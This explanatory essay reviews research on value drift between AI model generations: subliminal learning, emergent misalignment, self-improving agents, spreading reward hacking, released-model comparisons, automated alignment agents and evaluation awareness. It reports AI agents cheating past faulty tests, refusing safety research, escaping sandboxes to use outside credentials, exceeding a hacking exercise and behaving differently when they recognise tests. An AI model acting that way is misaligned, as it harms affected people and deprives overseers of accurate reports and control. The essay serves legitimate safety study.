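A model that writes training data for its successor might pass on more than anyone can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved wolves, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student", a fresh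 copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

In one version, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers, against a baseline of 9%, but only when it saw the same opening instruction in training and in the test, here a line telling it that it was ChatGPT. The figure was 13% without an opening instruction and below 1% with one that named Qwen instead.

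The effect also depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a limited set of additions to them. The effect faded if the set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect for dolphins or with the model Llama 3.1.

Cloud and colleagues had already found that subliminal learning fails when teacher and student come from different base models. A successor pretrained from scratch has a different base, so subliminal learning is unlikely to pass traits between full generations. The worry is more realistic when a developer repeatedly retrains one model on its own filtered answers. The LoRA explanation may also be incomplete, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show the effect reliably and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

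Models probably pass on most traits to their successors without a hidden channel. If a model flatters users and its successor is trained on those conversations, the flattery is visible in the training data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of bad behavior can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

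In a comparison experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class they were teaching on security, and training on the same code did not have this effect. This suggests that without that explanation, the model learns something about what kind of assistant it is, as well as how to write insecure code.

OpenAI researchers later found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore a model damaged in this way. Emergent misalignment is harder to notice than to undo, because a developer who trained a model on slightly faulty code would have little reason to ask it about enslaving people.

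### Agents that modify themselves

Betley's group chose the bad examples deliberately. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied systems that improve themselves through ordinary work and found that many still became less safe, which they call misevolution.

Some of these systems changed their own weights by setting themselves coding problems and learning from the solutions. All the models trained on self-generated data gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests afterwards, although nothing in the training data was openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two 200-step runs that were tested every ten steps.

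Other systems changed without any update to their weights. One coding agent worked on software tasks for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Another system spent 20 rounds improving its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to reach an answer. Shao and colleagues then asked both systems for harmful code.

| | Before | After self-improvement | After a simple repair |
|---|---|---|---|
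| Memory agent: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory agent: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow agent: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow agent: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The repairs were short instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, and they restored about a quarter of the lost refusals. Extra safety training did little better for one of the models that had changed its own weights. It raised the model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

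If the memory agent's refusals fell at a steady rate, it lost about 18% of the remaining ones in each round. But behaviour can also change suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, another agent was stable for 50 rounds, and a developer testing it then would have found nothing wrong. By round 60, its behaviour had collapsed. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

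These results measure safety habits more than values. An agent may stop refusing without wanting to do harm, because its notes are full of advice on finishing tasks. Its operator can delete those notes. Some of the self-trained models also began as base models, which had little safety training to lose.

The experiments on tools are even weaker evidence of value drift. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but nobody had tested them beforehand, so the figure can't show a change. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected only 2.7% of programs that contained hidden malicious code. When Shao and colleagues told it to check whether a program was safe, it rejected 68.5%, which suggests that it mostly hadn't checked without that instruction.

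### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI research increasingly involves many agents that read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

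Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

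The cheating didn't last long outside the conversation where it began. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

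This is not drift between generations, because the weights never changed, but it could become drift if a developer trained the next model on the shared record. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat during training also misbehaved on unrelated tasks, but it leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set would do lasting damage.

The 94% figure also may not generalise, because agents could never pass these tasks honestly, the first cheat was usually planted, and about 80% of the 20,111 agents were the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. That doesn't establish a general difference between developers, because another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

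### Unwanted behaviour across released models

Values change across successive models from the same developer, even when people correct each model before release. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured values in three model families, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and found that newer models' values formed tighter clusters than older models' did. Training models to follow instructions also shifted their values, in directions that differed from model to model.

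*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models behaved more like people in behavioural experiments with each generation, but that post-training made them less human-like again, and that this effect has grown. A less human-like model isn't necessarily worse, since it may, for example, be more patient than most people.

Studies of harmful behaviour also show no consistent direction of change. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four families and measured how often hostile prompts got harmful answers. The rate rose by 10% for Claude and 8% for GPT, and fell by 5% for Qwen and 7% for Pixtral. Claude still had the lowest expected harm in both phases of the study, and Pixtral the highest. GPT became harder to attack with text alone but easier to attack with text and images together, so a tester who used only text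 would have reported an improvement.

The best evidence that correction works comes from behaviour that had recently embarrassed developers. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

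By November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was less likely to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. OpenAI reports a similar fall, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra, on a test of whether models go beyond the target they have permission to attack.

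A twelvefold reduction within months is real progress, and the opposite of what would happen if drift simply accumulated. But both companies were measuring a failure they already knew about. OpenAI designed its test after an incident of the same kind, and a score of 0% on it doesn't mean that the underlying tendency has gone. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra still took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the internet was off limits.

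Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, because the recent incidents had made the company less certain.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) counts experience with its earlier models as evidence that its current ones have no severe undetected misalignment. That is reasonable if values change gradually. However, the report lists as a limitation that models' tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which is Soares's objection to relying on a good track record.

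### AI agents that repair alignment failures

If AI speeds up the production of new models, correcting their failures has to speed up as well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do this work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, cheating and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read the literature, write a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, check its scores and try again.

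For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give 28%. This made it hard to score well by improving only on the easiest benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

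The leading methods improved all ten behaviours on benchmarks that the agents hadn't been working on, and they still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

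In another experiment, closer to the question of successors, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, though the early version had already received some alignment training from people.

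Of the agents' 1,601 methods in the main study, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. That is far below Vaid's 94%, even though these agents also shared their code and results. However, they could do well honestly, and a monitor read their code before each run. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the agents themselves would not have recognised.

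A model could also sabotage safety work, which would be worse than cheating for a higher score. UK AISI points out that an AI research assistant has chances to weaken a future system's safeguards or put subtle bugs into the tools that monitor it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for such sabotage in four frontier models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, and confirmed no cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Such refusals would slow correction down, but they are easy to see.

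Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, which any real model would go through. They also expect repairs to fall behind as the remaining failures get harder to reproduce. An agent can try hundreds of ideas if each takes half an hour to test, but it might manage only a handful if the failure appears only after a model has worked for several days.

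### Tests that models recognise

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but newer models increasingly notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this awareness. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether the tested model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

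UK AISI found a much higher figure with a different measure. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This measure counts cases where the model considered the possibility, whether or not it acted on it.

A model's ability to recognise tests could hide a high rate of misbehaviour. As a worst case, suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of all tests, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of them, it misbehaves in 5.4% of the rest. If it recognises 96%, it misbehaves in 78% of the rest. The input percentages come from different tests, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves well only when it suspects a test. It might break rules more freely when it thinks that nothing is real.

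cheema objects that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but says almost nothing about its effect, neither how large it is nor in which direction it goes. Without that, a fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or some of each. Opus 5.5 is useful evidence here. It scored 3.3% on the sandbox test, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, with a noticeably lower rate of test awareness, so the extra awareness in Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem to have bought it a better score.

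### Judging work that has no score

Chen's agents worked on failures that a benchmark could measure. Much of alignment research has no such benchmark, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing or whether an argument that a model is safe is sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgement using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had discussed and rated the proposals, and the models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while a human expert would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

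Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model's score from chance. Even Fable 5 is borderline, since tossing a coin for each of 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. Newer models have not clearly improved. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The standard here is what researchers like, and researchers are sometimes wrong, so a model could lose points for having better judgment than they do. But models show a similar weakness when they are judged against later events. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers published in those areas in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field was taking, but much worse at turning a direction into the concrete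 approaches that researchers went on to use.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how poor judgement could cause drift even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose one model helps developers align the next. If they can't find a method that works, the developers know they have failed. A convincing safety case with an error that neither they nor the AI can spot is more dangerous, because the developers would then release the successor with confidence and use it to help align the one after it.

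### A direct test over several generations

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of value drift, in which models train their own successors for several generations and testers measure values at each step, though existing work covers parts of such a test.

| Evidence | Steps covered | Who shaped the training | What testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal learning | One | People, using a model's output | One planted preference |
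| Self-training systems | 200 small updates to one model | The model itself | Responses to harmful requests |
| Sonnet 5 correcting Opus 4.8 | One | An AI, for part of the training | Ten known failures |
| Families of released models | Two or more generations | Mostly people | Values and harmful answers |
| A direct test | Ten or so generations | Each model in turn | A broad set of choices |

A small version of the test would take little computing time. A researcher could start with an open model whose preferences are well documented and have it write training examples, grade the answers and choose which to keep. A fresh copy of the base model would train on those examples and then produce the training data for the next copy in the same way. If each generation trained for half an hour on one chip, as in Chen's study, ten lines of ten generations each would need 50 hours of training.

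Running ten lines would show whether drift is random or has a common cause that moves all ten the same way. The researcher would also need comparison lines that reuse the first model's data in every generation, since repeated training could change values even if the models passed nothing on. Some lines should switch to a different base model at each step, because subliminal learning fails between different base models.

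Small changes in values are hard to detect because a model doesn't always make the same choice twice. Suppose a model contradicts itself 5% of the time and each generation really changes 1% of its choices. A tester would need about 9,000 choices from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change after one generation. After ten generations of steady drift in one direction, about 10% of choices would have changed, and 160 from each model would be enough. Testers should therefore compare each model with the first one as well as with its parent, because the distance from the first model can keep growing even if every generation passes the comparison with its parent.

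To check whether an audit can detect value drift, a researcher could secretly train an unwanted goal into one line of successive models and ask a separate team to find it. If the team can't, its clean reports on other lines are weak evidence that those models haven't drifted. Scores that improve on familiar tests but not on newly written ones suggest that the models have learned the tests. Judges from outside the line should also grade some of the answers, because a judge from the same line may have drifted along with the model it is judging.

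Testers could also weaken a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. They would have to check its abilities at the same time, because a line of models that degrades through model collapse may stop doing harmful things only because it no longer can, which would look the same as better values on a chart of unwanted behaviour.

A small model can't design its successor's architecture or run a research programme, so good results from this experiment might not hold at a frontier developer. Bad results would be harder to dismiss, since the process would have gone wrong even in a simple case that people could check. Developers could run a larger version alongside their normal work by keeping old models available, testing every new one on the same hidden set of choices, and recording which parts of its training came from AI.
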